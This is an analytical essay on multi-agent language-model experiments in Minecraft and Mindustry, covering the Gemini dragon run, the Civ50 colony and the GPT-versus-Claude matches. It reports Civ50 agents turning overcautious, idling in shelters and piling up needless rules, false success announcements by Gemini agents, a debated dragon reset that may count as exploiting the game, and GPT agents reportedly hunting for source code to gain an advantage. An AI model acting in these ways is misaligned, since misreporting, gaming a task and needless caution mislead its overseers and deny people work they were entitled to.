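Benchmark tasks in Minecraft usually last minutes, and many of the models tested on them were small or already old. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a much longer run with Google's latest frontier model. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, put four agents into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, which players generally treat as finishing the game. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They divided the work, warned each other of danger and recovered each other's belongings without being told to. The researchers did not test one agent alone under the same conditions, so we don't know how much the four gained from working together.

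The AI researcher Jeff Clune had earlier told Scientific American that killing the dragon would be an even bigger goal than finding diamonds, which a learning program called Dreamer had done. The Google DeepMind paper came out on 15 October, according to Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026).

### What the agents received

The four players were copies of the same coding agent, each on its own cloud machine with the tools it normally uses for software work. To act in the game, an agent wrote a short JavaScript program for its Mineflayer character to carry out, then read the text that came back. For example, a program might have the character walk to a set of coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks.

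Faldor and colleagues gave the Gemini agents only the standard Mineflayer library and a plugin that finds routes around obstacles. Unlike MINDcraft, the setup included no ready-made commands, so the agents had to write the rest of the code themselves. They played on Easy, where monsters attack but do less damage than on Normal, and they had no map or route.

The game kept running while the agents thought. Each agent had a program running only about 40 per cent of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing code. Its character must often have stood still near monsters, which may explain many of the deaths.

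The agents' instructions about the game were one paragraph long, plus a note that they were a team of four. The paragraph set the goal, allowed any means "within the rules of survival mode", and left the players to "decide how to share the work". The agents also had general instructions, the same in every environment, to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons in a memory shared by the team, report honestly, and pursue the goal rather than exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

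Chat messages reached all four agents, so unlike agents in MineCollab, they did not need a separate conversation with each teammate. Each agent saw the messages only in the output of its next program.

### Thirteen hours to the End portal

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called Janesick proposed a way to divide the work. Within a minute, Auratian answered with a different plan and Gyldenia replied "Copy that!" Despite the competing proposals, the agents quickly settled into roles. Gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, and the fourth agent, Bulicame, dug for diamonds. Janesick smelted iron and made tools, while Auratian prepared a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld full of lava. The portal was working after 1 hour and 42 minutes. Janesick placed the last block of its frame, and Auratian lit it two seconds later.

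The team next needed Eyes of Ender, which point the way to the dragon's world and open the portal to it. Each eye takes an ender pearl, dropped by creatures called Endermen, and blaze powder, which comes from monsters in Nether fortresses. Janesick found a fortress while the other three agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and cannot fit under such a ceiling. The agents could therefore lure Endermen to the shelters while staying out of reach. After five and a half hours the team had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

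Getting the blaze powder home went less well and took more than six hours. Janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, Auratian posted a rule for the team. Two minutes later, Janesick explained the cause and suggested a fix.

The portal to the dragon's world is in an underground stronghold. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one, so two throws from different places are enough to locate it. Janesick did this in the eleventh hour:

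1. It threw one eye and recorded the starting point, (17.5, −164.5) on the map, and the direction of flight, (0.324, −0.946). The stronghold should then lie at (17.5 + 0.324*t*, −164.5 − 0.946*t*), where *t* is the distance from the throw in blocks.
2. It threw a second eye from another place and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, which gave a second line.
3. It calculated where the lines cross. The answer was (432, −1376), about 1,280 blocks from the first throw.

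The portal room was at (463, −1406), about 43 blocks (43 metres) from the estimate, which was close enough to start searching. Human players use the same method, and it was probably in Gemini's training data. Janesick made both throws and did the calculation alone, so the result is evidence of individual skill rather than teamwork.

Teamwork mattered more when the agents had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres from the village to the stronghold. Auratian had all twelve when it drowned 8 metres from Bulicame. Items dropped at death disappear after a few minutes. Janesick and Auratian each sent Bulicame the exact spot and the minute when the eyes would disappear, and Bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. Letting one agent carry every eye was an avoidable risk, but the team recovered quickly. At 13 hours and 17 minutes, Bulicame reported that the portal was open.

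### Fourteen hours against the dragon

The dragon lives in the End, a group of islands above a void that kills anyone who falls into it. The agents spent just over half the run trying to beat the dragon there, and it killed them 69 times. Between attempts they wrote rules for each other, such as "never wait on the platform where players arrive" and "approach the dragon only while it is perched".

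The main obstacle was the ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars, which kept restoring the dragon's health. About 21 hours into the run, Auratian pointed this out and worked out how to reach the crystals without a pickaxe. An agent could stack dirt under itself to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig its way back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes. Bulicame struck the final blow against the dragon 39 minutes later, with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left.

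Almost eight hours passed between the opening of the portal and Auratian's discovery. Guides to the game explain that the crystals heal the dragon, so Gemini's training data very likely included this information. Having four agents did not lead to its use any sooner, perhaps because they were copies of one model and tended to overlook the same things. Once one agent had a workable method, though, the others could use it straight away.

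### Deaths, errors and cost

The agents died 605 times in total before the win, and each died about once every 11 minutes on average. Ordinary monsters caused 351 of the deaths, the dragon 69, drowning 67, falls into the void 57 and lava 47, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026). The remaining 14 had other causes. In at least four of the void deaths, the agent jumped deliberately to leave the End quickly, since players who die return to their beds in the ordinary world.

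The team wrote 2,783 programs, of which 22 per cent ended in an error. It sent 229 chat messages, about one for every twelve programs. The agents needed few messages partly because they also had shared notes.

By the time they won, the four players had made about 24,000 calls to the model. Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost at $520 using Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard price. The cost was lower because 91 per cent of the input was repeated text that the model had already processed and stored.

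Some press reports give higher figures. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* puts the cost at $810, or $1,620 at the standard price. Those figures cover the whole session, including a fifth agent that observed the game and another day of activity after the dragon died. 24tv.ua's *ИИ-агенты Google первыми в мире получили уникальное достижение в Minecraft*, which draws on a report by IGN, divides the $1,620 by the 27 hours to get $60 an hour. That rate includes the cost of the extra day but not its hours. The four players alone cost about $38 an hour at the standard price and $19 at the introductory one.

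### Which behaviour the instructions asked for

Faldor and colleagues describe the team's habits in a section called "Emergent Behaviors" and openly state how much of this behavior the agents had been instructed to show. The table compares what the agents were told with what they did.

| Behaviour | Relevant instructions | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The players decide how to share the work | Proposed roles and settled on them |
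| Rescues | None | Recovered items after a teammate's death |
| Shared notes | Record lessons in the team's memory | Chose what to record, including coordinates and faults in their tools |
| Reusable tools | Build and refine your own tools | Wrote 42 helper functions |
| Corrections | Check results and report honestly | Corrected two false announcements |

The roles and rescues are the best candidates for emergent behaviour, although the instructions did assume that the players would share the work somehow. The agents all started with the same model and instructions, so the differences between them must have come from their messages, their notes or what happened to them in the game.

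The roles were also fairly loose. Gyldenia began by gathering food and later destroyed six of the ten crystals. Janesick made tools, found the fortress and located the stronghold. These roles are partly a list of what each agent ended up doing, and any group of four would produce such a list even if its members never coordinated. Blocking the chat for the first hour of some runs would help show how much the early discussion mattered. If all four agents then smelted iron and nobody looked for food, that would suggest the discussion had prevented a good deal of duplicated work.

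Bulicame's rescue of the eyes was useful coordination, but like Alice's offer of sugar canes in AgentVerse, it required no generosity. The messages are more impressive because they arrived in time and contained the two things Bulicame needed to know, a place and a deadline.

Some of the best evidence that the agents learned from each other comes from a crafting fix. Nineteen minutes into the run, Gyldenia warned the others about a fault in how Mineflayer crafts items and explained how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it. As copies of one model, the agents might have found similar fixes separately, but the warning probably saved the others some failed attempts. The agents had instructions to share notes, so the sharing itself was not emergent, but they decided what was worth sharing.

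Other helper functions mainly made the agents better individual players. One ran in the background and kept a character afloat in water while its agent was thinking. Another stopped leftover code from a program that had run out of time, and agents referred to it in 1,519 programs. In earlier experiments, researchers wrote much of this kind of code themselves, but the Gemini agents wrote their own, so more of the team's performance comes from the model.

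### Two false announcements

The first of the two corrections came after Auratian's program announced a success that had not happened. Two minutes later, Auratian withdrew the claim and explained that the message came from "an unguarded script branch". This means Auratian had written the announcement into the program in advance, and the program sent it without checking whether the action had worked.

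In the second case, Janesick burned to death and one second later reported that it was on its way back with twelve portions of blaze powder. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The timing suggests that this message was also part of a program, though Janesick may have sent it without knowing it had died.

In both cases the agent's words did not match what had happened. In Project Sid, Altera built a central controller to prevent such mismatches. It would not have helped Auratian, because the same program already produced both the announcement and the action. The program needed to read the result of the action before it sent the message.

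The instructions asked the agents to report honestly and check their results, so Auratian's correction is a good example of following them. Gyldenia went a little further by checking a teammate's claim, though the contradiction may have been easy to spot because the standard game announces every death in chat. The correction stopped the team from planning around powder it no longer had. By contrast, Alice's false report in AgentVerse went unchallenged.

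Two examples are too few to show how reliable the agents' reports were. Measuring that would require comparing every claim of success in the 229 messages with the server's log and counting the false ones the team missed. Faldor and colleagues counted messages of different kinds by matching simple patterns in the text, but this method cannot show whether a claim was true.

### Reading the dragon's mind and emptying its world

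Two of the team's methods in the End may count as exploiting the game. The agents read the dragon's internal state, including a number that identifies its current phase of behaviour. When the dragon got stuck, they also reset it by leaving the End, which the game stops running when no players are there. All four jumped into the void within six minutes of each other, seventeen and a half hours into the run.

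The agents' instructions for the game allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, while their general instructions prohibited exploiting flaws in the environment. Reading the dragon's state seems acceptable under both, because Mineflayer was the agents' only way to perceive the game and it supplied this information without any cheat command.

It was still a large advantage over a human player, who has to judge the dragon's behaviour by watching it. Mineflayer also lets agents detect ore and monsters behind solid rock. Many public servers would ban a person for using software that did this. The agents kept to their rules, but this information made their task easier than a human player's, and comparisons with human times should take that into account.

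Resetting the dragon is closer to exploitation, because it relies on how the game saves computing power and the designers probably didn't intend it as a tactic. But the dragon had got stuck, which was itself a fault, and the reset returned the fight to roughly its normal state. The agents still needed almost ten more hours to win. The case for exploitation would be much stronger if they had deliberately trapped the dragon and attacked it while it couldn't fight back. The observing agent flagged no specification gaming.

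Reasonable people could still disagree about the reset. Human speedrunners, who compete to finish the game as fast as possible, avoid such arguments by ranking runs without glitches separately. Researchers could similarly state in advance whether agents may reset an opponent. They could also check whether the agents discussed the question before they jumped. Agents that noticed and weighed the conflict between their instructions would be easier to trust than agents that never thought about it.

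The reset also required coordination, because all four agents had to be out of the End at the same time, long enough for the dragon to reset. Unlike Alem's synchronous tasks, it allowed some delay between the agents. A single player could have reset the dragon by leaving alone, so coordination was necessary only because there were several agents.

### The stated limits and two earlier dragon kills

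Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agents perceived the game through code, and playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Gemini already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run tested whether it could turn that knowledge into working programs, not whether it could learn an unfamiliar game. The agents failed often, and six server restarts interrupted play for about 20 minutes. The paper describes a single run, which doesn't show how reliably such a team would win.

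Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this was the first time AI agents had completed the game from start to finish on their own, using only standard Mineflayer, without a preselected world or game-specific tools written by people. That claim is narrower than some headlines suggest. They mention two other projects that killed the dragon a few weeks earlier with more help.

In the first, from mid-September, a developer known as AI Bengineering gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made tools for playing Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that this agent needed 388 tool calls and died only once. The agent played on Normal, a harder setting than the Gemini team's.

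The engineer Ronak Malde published the second on 20 September. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* (2026) explains how two models controlled one character. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the overall plan, and a fast model called Jev chose each action from a set of options. Jev kept acting while Astra updated the plan, much like the parallel planning of Li and colleagues. The character killed the dragon by exploding beds next to it, a trick that human speedrunners use. Malde had chosen the world and the route beforehand and supplied known coordinates.

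| | Gemini team | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra and Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Four | One | One |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| Main help with the game | Standard Mineflayer and route-finding | 37 high-level tools | Chosen world, route and coordinates |
| Time | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s |
| Model cost | About $520 | About $93 | Less than $1 |

### Why the runs cannot settle what teamwork added

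On these figures, the lone Claude agent finished in about a seventh of the time, at less than a fifth of the cost, and with one death instead of 605. But the two runs also used different models and, more importantly, different tools, so the comparison does not show that the Gemini agents got in each other's way. The Gemini agents had to write and debug their own code for fighting and crossing lava while monsters attacked them. Good ready-made tools for these tasks could have prevented hundreds of deaths, however many agents were playing. Malde's result is even weaker evidence about teamwork, because ordinary hostile monsters do not threaten players on Peaceful difficulty and the character already knew where to go.

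The opposite conclusion, that the Gemini team won because it worked together, has no better support. Three agents collected pearls while the fourth looked for a fortress, which probably saved time. Bulicame was close enough to reach the eyes before they vanished, whereas a lone player who drowned far from its bed might have lost them. But a lone player might also have won without these advantages. One agent could have thrown both eyes to find the stronghold, built a dirt pillar beside each crystal, and learned the dragon's habits over many attempts. It also wouldn't have had to read messages or wait for teammates before resetting the dragon.

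A better comparison would be to run one Gemini agent alone in a copy of the team's world, with the same instructions, tools and difficulty. Researchers would need to test both the single agent and the team in several worlds, since a nearby fortress or village can shorten a run by hours. Li and colleagues' comparison of three agents with one is a poor guide here, because the Gemini run depended far more on fighting and on code that the agents wrote themselves.

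A second comparison could keep all four agents but remove the chat and the shared notes. If this silent team did almost as well as the full team, most of the benefit would come from having more players, and the messages would matter less than they appear to. If it did worse than the single agent, as the silent team did in *AgentWorld*, the agents would need to communicate just to make up for the extra difficulty of working in a group. Ten runs each of the full and silent teams would cost roughly $10,000 at the introductory price, or about $520 per run, if each took about as long as the first.

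## Civ50, October 2026: fifty agents told to build a civilization

Civ50 gave fifty agents one goal, "Build a thriving civilization", according to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor, ran the experiment with Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers. The agents acquired a leader, a ration ledger, permits and appointed operators, but the colony never thrived. They sent about 5,900 messages in three hours and spent most of that time hungry in crowded shelters. By comparison, the four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon, in an experiment published the same month, sent 229 messages in 27 hours.

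### One goal and a shared computer

All fifty agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and played in a survival world. Y Combinator wrote a new harness for the experiment, building on Mineflayer and taking ideas from MINDcraft. Each agent could observe the world, keep notes, send direct messages to other agents, and write and run scripts. The agents also had a directory of everyone in the colony and a shared computer where they could leave files for each other.

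The researchers specified much less of the society than in Project Sid. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that they assigned no posts and set up no system of government.

The agents needed coordination almost immediately. Gathering wood first is sensible for one player, but with fifty doing it at once, nearly every tree within reach of the starting point was gone within 90 seconds. A later plan for the colony included replanting saplings and looking for wood farther away. It also listed three agents' storage sites, with a request that the others not build any more.

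### How Ada became leader

Ada, the first agent in the directory, wrote the plan. Of the other 49 agents, 46 sent their first message to Ada, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. Ada received 616 messages during the run, compared with about 118 per agent if messages had been spread evenly.

The first name in the directory may have served as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people who cannot confer all choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. The agents had a use for a common contact but no quick way to elect one.

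But the agents may have written to Ada without thinking about each other, because fifty copies of one model reading the same list could share a habit of starting at the top. Researchers could test this by giving each agent the directory in a different order and telling them all that the orders differ. Agents acting from habit would each write to the first name on their own list, and no leader would arise. Agents looking for a focal point would search for something they all had in common, such as the name that comes first alphabetically. That name could be Ada again, so researchers would also have to change the names.

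Either way, the early messages gave Ada information that the others lacked, so writing to Ada again became more useful. Agents began asking for its approval. Its plan recorded where the chests, crops and shelter entrance were, who was injured, and who would hunt or plant at dawn. This was valuable to agents that could each see only a small part of the world. However, nothing suggests that Ada was better suited to lead than any other copy of the same model.

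### Twenty-two deaths in the first night

There were 22 deaths on the first night, all before minute 20. A zombie chased and killed Rafe, who was mining coal. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while putting up torches in a quarry. It then turned the skeleton's bone into bone meal, a fertilizer, and carried this to the farm, where a spider killed it.

After that, the agents avoided risk. They abandoned many of their early projects and spent the following nights huddled in shelters. There were only 12 more deaths in the remaining 160 minutes, about one every 13 minutes, so the caution probably did help keep agents alive.

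The agents seemed to value staying alive more than they needed to. Y Combinator says that an agent that died lost only the equipment it carried. In the standard game, players also respawn with full health and a full hunger bar. One agent, Orla, was stranded far from the colony with 1.4 of its 20 health points and 4 of its 20 food points. If the standard rule applied, dying would have healed Orla, fed it and probably brought it home. The Gemini agents had used this kind of shortcut when they jumped into the void to leave the End.

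Equipment mattered more once the nearby trees were gone, because a lost pickaxe was harder to replace. But agents could have left their best tools in a chest before a dangerous trip, and tools were of little use to an agent waiting underground.

The set-up may also have encouraged the caution. Each death added a line to a file called death_log.md on the agents' computer. The log left out trips that ended well, so an agent that read it would overestimate the danger. The goal could have had a similar effect, because a civilization whose members keep dying doesn't seem to be thriving. Researchers could rerun the colony without the log, or tell the agents that they lose only their equipment when they die, and compare how many go out on the second night.

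### Hunger and the food ledger

After the third night, roughly an hour into the run, Ada told the colony to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting, and to "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks". Ámbito points out that this protected the agents but made it harder to obtain resources.

Hunger then gave the agents another reason to stay inside. In a memo, Ada told the colony to send well-fed agents to expand the farm, while Ada stayed at the shelter to save energy. Less work outside meant less food, which left fewer agents fit to work outside. The colony had started from a weak position because Ada's first plan listed only six wheat plants. A loaf takes three wheat, so one harvest would have made two loaves for fifty agents.

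Bram's fishing rod is a good example of the trap. Bram asked eleven agents for string to make a rod and eventually killed a spider to get some. According to Berliner Zeitung, Bram was too hungry to walk to the water once the rod was ready, and gave the rod away. PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* instead reports that Bram was injured and thought the 70-block trip too dangerous. A Minecraft character normally walks that distance in about 16 seconds.

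An agent called Ines managed the rationing. It kept a shared file listing hungry agents by urgency, with their health, food level and location. Agents asked Ines for food, and it told them what to take and from which chest. In one message, it allowed Lorcan, who was down to 3 food points, a single cooked cod, with instructions to eat it and report back.

Lorcan's request comes closer to a conflict between private and common interest than most behaviour in these experiments, because two agents cannot eat the same fish. It is still weak evidence of self-restraint, because nobody had told the agents to put their own survival first.

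The ledger also had safeguards against false reports like Alice's in AgentVerse. It opened with a warning that its values came from agents' reports and might be out of date. Ada's memo included a rule against marking a ration as served until someone had checked that the right agent had received and eaten it.

### A rule for every mishap

The colony's best-known rule was to hand over food through chests labelled with the recipient's name. The agents adopted it after Ada threw a cooked chicken to Noor, who was hungry, and Esme picked it up and ate it. They chose the rule in a review that they said was not meant to assign blame. PlayGround.ru says the food was bread and the review took three minutes.

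Berliner Zeitung reports that "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, including 85 warnings. That is a lot of warnings for the loss of one meal, but rates would give a better comparison than counts, because an incident early in the run leaves more time for messages after it.

The rule itself was reasonable. In the standard game, characters automatically pick up items they walk over, so throwing food in a crowded shelter is unreliable. Ada's memo banned only "crowded tosses", so an agent could still have thrown food to a teammate standing alone.

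The fertilizer appointment is harder to defend. Four agents spent eleven minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one wheat plant, which would yield enough wheat for a third of a loaf. Putting one agent in charge prevents duplicated work, a common failure in MineCollab, but here duplication would have wasted almost nothing.

The eleven-minute discussion may also have done little harm. An agent can leave messages waiting while it does something else, and agents ordered to stay in a shelter had little else to do. That order probably did much more damage than the discussion.

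These episodes suggest that the bureaucracy grew as agents wrote rules after things went wrong, then kept them in circulation through shared files and repeated warnings. The agents could see the loss that a rule was meant to prevent, but not the food they might have gathered without the rule. None of the accounts mentions the colony dropping a rule or giving an agent the job of removing old ones.

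The Gemini agents also wrote rules after deaths, but theirs explained how to attempt the dangerous task more safely, such as approaching the dragon only while it was perched. This may be because killing the dragon required them to leave shelter, whereas agents told to build a civilization could hide, share out fish and still believe they were making some progress. If so, a more concrete goal, such as a village with fifty beds and a farm that feeds everyone, should lead to fewer prohibitions.

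### Simpler causes

Message traffic could explain some of the delays. Civ50's agents sent an average of 39 messages each per hour, compared with about two for the Gemini agents. Each Gemini message reached all three teammates at once, but even if each counts as three, Civ50's rate was about six times as high. Ada received a message every 17 or 18 seconds on average. If agents were waiting for Ada to get through a backlog, they would seem obsessed with permission even if each had asked only once. Timestamps could show how much of a delay was discussion and how much was waiting for a reply.

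Faults in the tools may have caused some of the rules. Ada warned in the memo that the tool's record of who had picked up an item was not enough to prove delivery. If that record was often wrong, checking every ration was sensible.

The model's training is another possible cause. Developers often train assistants to check with the user before doing something risky or irreversible. With no user in the game, GPT-6.1 Sol may have treated Ada as one. This would explain why some agents asked permission to remove grass, as Berliner Zeitung reports. It explains less well why the agents cut down nearly all the trees in the first 90 seconds without waiting for approval. Running the colony with a different model would help separate the effect of training from that of the harness.

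These causes can operate together, and we can't tell from one run how much each contributed. Y Combinator later started a colony of 25 agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra. That changes both the model and the number of agents, so if the colony did better, we wouldn't know which change was responsible. The most useful comparison would be ten agents on GPT-6.1 Sol in a copy of the same world, where they would need a fifth as much food and Ada would have far fewer messages to handle.

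The researchers said that the colony's behaviour "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. They had seen coding agents become fixated on one step or role and turn overcautious when something looked risky. Their comparison is an impression rather than a measurement. PlayGround.ru goes further, attributing to the researchers the view that current models tend towards collective paralysis under threat unless people keep supervising them, which is far more than one colony can establish.

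### GPT against Claude in Bed Wars and Mindustry

The researchers also had teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents compete against teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 agents. The first contest was Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team protects its own bed and tries to destroy the other team's. Players can respawn only while their bed is intact. With ten agents on each side, the GPT team used more aggressive and elaborate strategies, while the Claude team was more defensive.

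A fault in a tool prevented agents from breaking blocks. GPT agents diagnosed it and told their teammates how to get around it, but several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. Sharing the workaround was useful coordination because one agent's discovery could help its nine teammates. Gyldenia similarly warned the Gemini team about a crafting fault.

The fault also makes the difference in style hard to interpret. Attackers usually have to break through the blocks around a bed, so an agent that believes this is impossible has good reason to stay at home and defend. The fault may therefore have caused some of Claude's caution. Repeating the contest with a working tool would show whether it did.

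The winner is also unclear. *50 ИИ-агентов попытались построить цивилизацию в Minecraft, но увязли в бюрократии* (2026) says in its subheading that GPT teams beat Claude in the combat modes, but it reports a score only for the second contest.

That contest took place in Mindustry, a separate real-time game in which players build factories and defences and command units. Tom's Hardware mistakenly describes it as part of Minecraft. Each side had fifty agents, according to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026). GPT won six of the seven matches, but that is too few matches to say much about how large its advantage was.

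The researchers compared the GPT team to a hive, with finely divided tasks and very frequent messages. The Claude team had a single leader but made decisions more democratically. The researchers thought the GPT team's organisation was better suited to a fast game. But the teams also used different models, so GPT may have won because its agents were faster or better at the game. Giving both teams the same command structure would help separate these explanations.

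Civ50 also suggests that hive-like behavior is not a fixed trait of the model. GPT-6.1 Sol worked like a hive in Mindustry, but in Minecraft it had asked Ada for approval and appointed a fertilizer operator. Time pressure may explain the difference, since an agent under attack cannot wait eleven minutes for a decision.

ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet article, says that GPT agents, unlike Claude agents, looked for source code that would give them an advantage in the contests. This may also have helped them win, in which case the 6–1 result partly measures willingness to look outside the game. Whether the search was cheating depends on what the rules allowed.

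*PillagerBench* (2025) offers a more controlled way to run such contests. It tests teams of language-model agents against each other in Minecraft in real time, over several rounds, and includes opponents programmed to follow fixed rules. Researchers can therefore test two models against the same opponent, or change one part of a team, such as its messaging, and measure the effect. In a direct match between GPT and Claude, by contrast, each side's result also depends on how well the other plays.

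Fixed opponents also have a drawback, because a team can do well by learning their habits. The benchmark's own system, TactiCrafter, writes its tactics in ordinary language and adapts them to its opponents, and it did better than the simpler systems in the comparison. But a team that adapts well to a predictable script might still struggle against opponents that also adapt, so researchers would need to test teams against both kinds of opponent.

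## What the experiments can show about coordination, and where they mislead

The experiments from AgentVerse to Civ50 differ in size, purpose and method, so they support different kinds of conclusions. In the table, "same" means all the agents in a team ran on one model.

| Experiment | Agents | Models | Goal | Instructions on teamwork | Comparison runs | Number of runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
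| AgentVerse | 2–3 | Same | Craft an item | Talk until they agree | None in Minecraft | Not stated | Selected episodes |
| Project Sid | 5–500 (1,000 without measurements) | Same | Varied, such as surviving as a village | Prompts to be pro-social, some fixed roles | Modules removed, tax law frozen | 1–6 per condition | Measurements and anecdotes |
| MineCollab | 2–5 | Same | Cook, craft or build | Work together and share | No messages, no memory, plans withheld | 220 tasks per model | Scores |
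| Alem | 3 | Same, plus two mixed teams | Collect achievements | Game text lists the joint actions | No messages, no notes, less reasoning, one agent alone | 10–20 games per model and difficulty | Scores with intervals |
| TickingCollabBench | Varied | Same | Beat a deadline or a monster | Negotiate, or follow a central plan | Paused game, central planner, rule-based program | Set of 634 tasks | Scores |
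| Gemini dragon run | 4 | Same | Kill the dragon | Decide how to share the work | None | 1 | Full log |
| Civ50 colony | 50 | Same | Build a thriving civilization | None reported | None | 1 | Messages and episodes |
| Mindustry matches | 50 a side | Same within each team | Beat the other team | None reported | None | 7 | Number of wins |

The most widely supported conclusion is that agents need messages to act jointly. Teams did worse without them in MineCollab, Alem and *AgentWorld*. Each used a different game and harness, so a flaw in one harness could not explain all the results. Most other claims about these agents depend on a single experiment.

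### How much a few runs can prove

Faldor and colleagues describe only one run by the Gemini team, a success, so the team's success rate remains very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The lower limit is 2.5 per cent because the standard exact method excludes only rates that would give the team less than a 2.5 per cent chance of winning its single run. Ten wins in ten runs would narrow the interval to between 69 and 100 per cent.

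The number of attempts before the published one also matters. Faldor and colleagues say their run was the first they launched. If they had launched forty and described only the one that succeeded, the result would suggest that the team nearly always fails.

The seven Mindustry matches between GPT and Claude teams, which GPT won 6–1 according to Tom's Hardware, are also weak evidence. If the teams were equally good, GPT would win at least six matches in 8 of the 128 equally likely sequences of wins and losses, or about 6 per cent of the time. Nobody seems to have predicted that GPT would be stronger, and a 6–1 win for Claude would have looked just as striking, so the more relevant figure is the 12.5 per cent chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction. Twelve wins in fourteen matches would be the same proportion but much better evidence, because equal teams would produce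 a result at least that lopsided only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

Adding agents does not make up for a lack of runs. Civ50's fifty agents shared one map, one disastrous first night and one set of orders from Ada, so the colony's later caution counts as one observation, not fifty. The first messages to Ada are a partial exception because, according to Ámbito, the agents sent them immediately, before they could have influenced each other much. Those messages are good evidence of how this model reacts to this directory, but not of how colonies develop afterwards.

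The remedy is more runs, which are cheap in some games. *Agent Island*, a benchmark in which language-model agents cooperate, persuade and compete, covers 999 games between 49 models. A statistical model estimates each player's skill from the results, with a range of uncertainty. Minecraft runs cost more, but other researchers can at least repeat Civ50, because its makers published the software, Berliner Zeitung reports.

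### Four agents against one with the same budget

A team can beat a single agent merely because it uses more computing power. To allow for this, researchers can define the gain from teamwork at a total budget *B* as

*G*(*B*) = *S*<sub>team</sub>(*B*) − *S*<sub>one</sub>(*B*),

where *S*<sub>team</sub> is the average score of a team whose members spend *B* between them, and *S*<sub>one</sub> is the average score of one agent that may spend all of *B*. The budget can be money or the amount of text the models process.

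An invented example shows how much this can change a conclusion:

| Set-up | Total budget | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents with $10 each | $40 | 70 |
| One agent | $10 | 50 |
| One agent | $40 | 80 |

The team scores 70, which is 20 points more than a lone agent with $10. But a lone agent with the team's full $40 budget scores 80, so at an equal budget teamwork lowers the score by 10 points. The lone agent could spend the extra $30 continuing the task, without reading messages or repeating a teammate's discoveries.

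None of the Minecraft experiments makes this comparison. *AgentWorld*'s single agent with every role comes closest, but it had fewer actions than a team. Whether the Gemini run looks fast depends on how effort is measured. It took 27 hours, compared with the median of 45 hours that Faldor and colleagues cite for human players to finish the game, but it used four players, for a total of about 109 player-hours.

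A team may still be worth using when time is short. The newsletter Understanding AI describes results from Claude Opus 5.5's documentation in which 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 within two hours, though the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. It also reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, of how much agents get in each other's way. In the economic model he uses, *N* workers progress *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if the work divides perfectly. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, so four of them would work 2 to 2.6 times as fast as one but do 1.5 to 2 times as much total work to finish the job.

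On that evidence, the main benefit of using a team is speed. But in a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, also described by Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and one task was finished only by a team. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Killing the dragon is such a task, so the Gemini team might have outperformed a single agent with the same budget.

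Separating the benefit of communication from the benefit of having more agents requires comparing a team with a group of the same size whose members work separately. Comparing the team with a single agent mixes the two benefits. Anthropic used a same-size comparison in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to review each other's findings, then compared them with its usual method of running agents in parallel. In Minecraft, the equivalent for a team of four would be to run four agents in separate copies of the same world and compare the team's result with the best of those four.

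### What the agents knew beforehand

An agent that already knows a withheld recipe does not need to ask for it, and prior knowledge can also look like teamwork. Players have written a lot about dividing work on shared servers, so an agent that proposes that one agent find food while another mines iron may be repeating a common plan rather than responding to the team's situation.

An easy way to check whether agents already know the withheld recipe is to ask each of them before the run starts. A stronger test is to change the recipes, which Minecraft allows through data files. If the new cake needs a carrot instead of an egg, an agent that looks for an egg without first asking its partner is relying on memory rather than the team's knowledge.

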